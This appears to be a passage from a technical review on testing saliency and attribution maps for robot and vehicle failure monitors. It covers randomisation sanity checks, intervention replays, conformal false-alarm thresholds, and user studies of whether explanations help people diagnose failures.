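If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer and comparing the maps before and after. The paper also examined networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks fitted more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should have differed from those of networks trained on the correct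 labels.

Plain gradients changed in both tests. So did GradCAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, produced almost the same maps whatever the weights were. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without any training.

As the researchers randomised more of the network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions changed almost immediately, but people could still recognise a bird in the map after several layers. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If a robot's elbow reading is 10 units from its baseline and its wrist reading is 0.1 units from its own, the elbow will get the higher attribution unless the wrist's gradient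 is more than 100 times as large. A map that highlights the joint that moved most may therefore look convincing even if the monitor has learned nothing. Munn and colleagues use integrated gradients in RAPT, so comparing RAPT's maps with those of a randomised copy would be a useful check.

The test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that a map is correct. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed too.

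Ahmed and colleagues included similar controls in their study of named features. They found no nameable features in an untrained copy of OpenVLA, and none when they shuffled the concept labels. But another control revealed a weakness in how features are named in the part of π0.5 that produces movements. For concepts that apply to a whole planned movement, such as an open hand, 3,231 random directions met the requirements for a name and covered 21 concepts, while the method's own 61 features covered 22. Names for these concepts are therefore weak evidence of what a feature represents, and Ahmed and colleagues count the concepts separately.

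### Replaying the run with one thing changed

For the car and the yellow line, reruns with one thing changed would give these results:

| Change | Warning? | Crash? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Paint over the line | No | Yes |
| Keep the line and approach at 15 m/s | Yes | No |

The line affects only the monitor's warning, and the crash depends on the speed, which has no effect on the monitor, so an engineer who recorded only the warning would wrongly conclude that the line was the problem.

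Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this approach to check attribution maps of networks that play Atari games. They first examined 11 papers that used such maps to explain a network's behaviour. Of the 46 claims in these papers, only three had additional or more direct experimental support.

They then tested their own explanations in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the network used it as a guide. They changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The network played worse, typically because it lost its life early, so the display did affect its behaviour. But the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was at most 0.27, so the map was little help in identifying when the altered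 display was harming play.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the maps highlighted it, and moving enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. Someone watching them could easily have thought otherwise, because the maps seemed to highlight enemies close to the player.

Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and used the game to render the new image. Most attribution methods alter the pixels instead, which can produce images the game could never show. For a robot, the equivalent is to move an object in the simulator instead of blurring it in the camera image.

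A change to the state can still alter more than the engineer intended. For example, testing the car on the road without a yellow line would also lower its speed, so the result would not show which of the two changes mattered. Even a replay that changes only what was intended shows the effect only for that run, and it depends on the simulator, like the other interventions described earlier.

Ahmed and colleagues held features inside the network at a high value to see how the arm moved. As a control, they held unrelated features or random directions at the same strength. This control matters because any large disturbance might move the arm. For the 12 OpenVLA concepts where holding the chosen features worked best, the control raised the share of movements in the named direction by at most 8 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature at the right moment would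 have prevented a failure.

### Controlling false alarms in a thousand places

A map also needs a rule for which cells to highlight. A map with 50 time steps and 20 channels has 1,000 cells, so if each cell had its own threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a normal run would have 50 highlighted cells on average. The same problem arises over time steps alone. Römer and colleagues got fewer false alarms from thresholds set for the whole run than from thresholds set separately for each step.

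One solution is to divide the permitted 5% equally among the cells, which leaves 0.005% for each. A conformal threshold is one of the scores from N past runs, and its rank, given by the formula described earlier, is at most N only if

N ≥ 1/ε − 1.

With ε = 0.00005, the engineer needs at least 19,999 normal runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor cannot highlight anything. If each run takes ten seconds, collecting 19,999 runs takes about 56 hours.

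It is much cheaper to calibrate the largest score in each run. Because some channels vary more than others, the engineer first rescales the score a(t, i) of each cell:

z(t, i) = (a(t, i) − m(t, i)) / s(t, i).

Here m(t, i) and s(t, i) are the cell's mean and standard deviation in a separate set of normal runs. The engineer then records the largest z in each calibration run and applies the conformal formula to these maxima. With ε = 0.05, at least 19 runs are needed, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest of the maxima. The map highlights every cell whose z exceeds the threshold. If the new run is normal and exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that the map highlights any cell is at most 5%.

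The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the actual rate is above 10%. With 199 runs, that chance falls below 1%. One cell with occasional extreme values can also raise the threshold for all the others, so the map may miss smaller faults elsewhere.

Both methods limit false alarms in normal runs, but neither proves what caused a crash. If the normal runs all come from the road without a yellow line, the part of the image that contains the line will be far above the threshold in every crash. The map will correctly show that the line is unusual, but not that it caused the crash. Similarly, once the faulty distance sensor has delayed the braking, the speed may also exceed its threshold, even though the speed sensor works correctly.

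### Do the explanations help people?

Even a correct location is useful only if it helps someone find or fix the problem. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts who analyse business processes. The experts used attribution plots to make decisions in two invented cases. In one, a model predicted whether a patient with a fracture would recover quickly. The other was about closing bank accounts.

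The experts generally found the plots easy to use and reasonably helpful. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the plots made the experts' decisions faster or more accurate. In one task, four experts made the right decision for the wrong reason, because they looked only at the latest point in a plot that covered several moments, and that point happened to suggest the right answer. A study that counted only correct answers would have recorded these decisions as successes for the plots.

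The four experts with machine learning experience were more cautious. They pointed out that the plots showed correlations, and one refused to do part of the tasks for that reason. Several experts wanted to see the effect of changing something, which a replay could show.

Studies with robots have measured diagnosis more directly. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked people without technical training to identify why a simulated kitchen robot had failed and how to help it. Some received no explanation, and others were told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find an object. The explanations that helped most also gave the reason, such as the object being hidden from view, and what the robot had done just before. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves and knew they were correct. In a second test, explanations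 generated by a neural network worked equally well in a simulated office it had not been trained on.

*Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) describes a study in which each participant diagnosed 16 robot failures without help, then 16 different ones. Some groups received explanations in the second round. The change between rounds shows how much each person improved, and comparing the groups shows how much of the improvement came from practice rather than the explanations.

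Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people and a robot fill a shelf together. Whether people resolved a failure depended on the type of failure as well as on how detailed the robot's explanation was. In *REX* (2024), participants reported more trust and satisfaction when a robot explained the reasons for a problem and its repair. But people may also trust a convincing explanation that is wrong.

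None of these studies involved a vehicle or asked engineers to find a defect in a learned controller. The robot studies also used explanations in words, not maps of times and channels, so their results may not apply to such maps.

A more direct test would be to give engineers recordings of failures with known causes and measure how long they take to find each cause. One group would get correct maps, another would get maps that highlight the wrong place, and a third would get no maps. If the group with incorrect maps took longer than the group without maps, the engineers would be trusting the maps without checking them.
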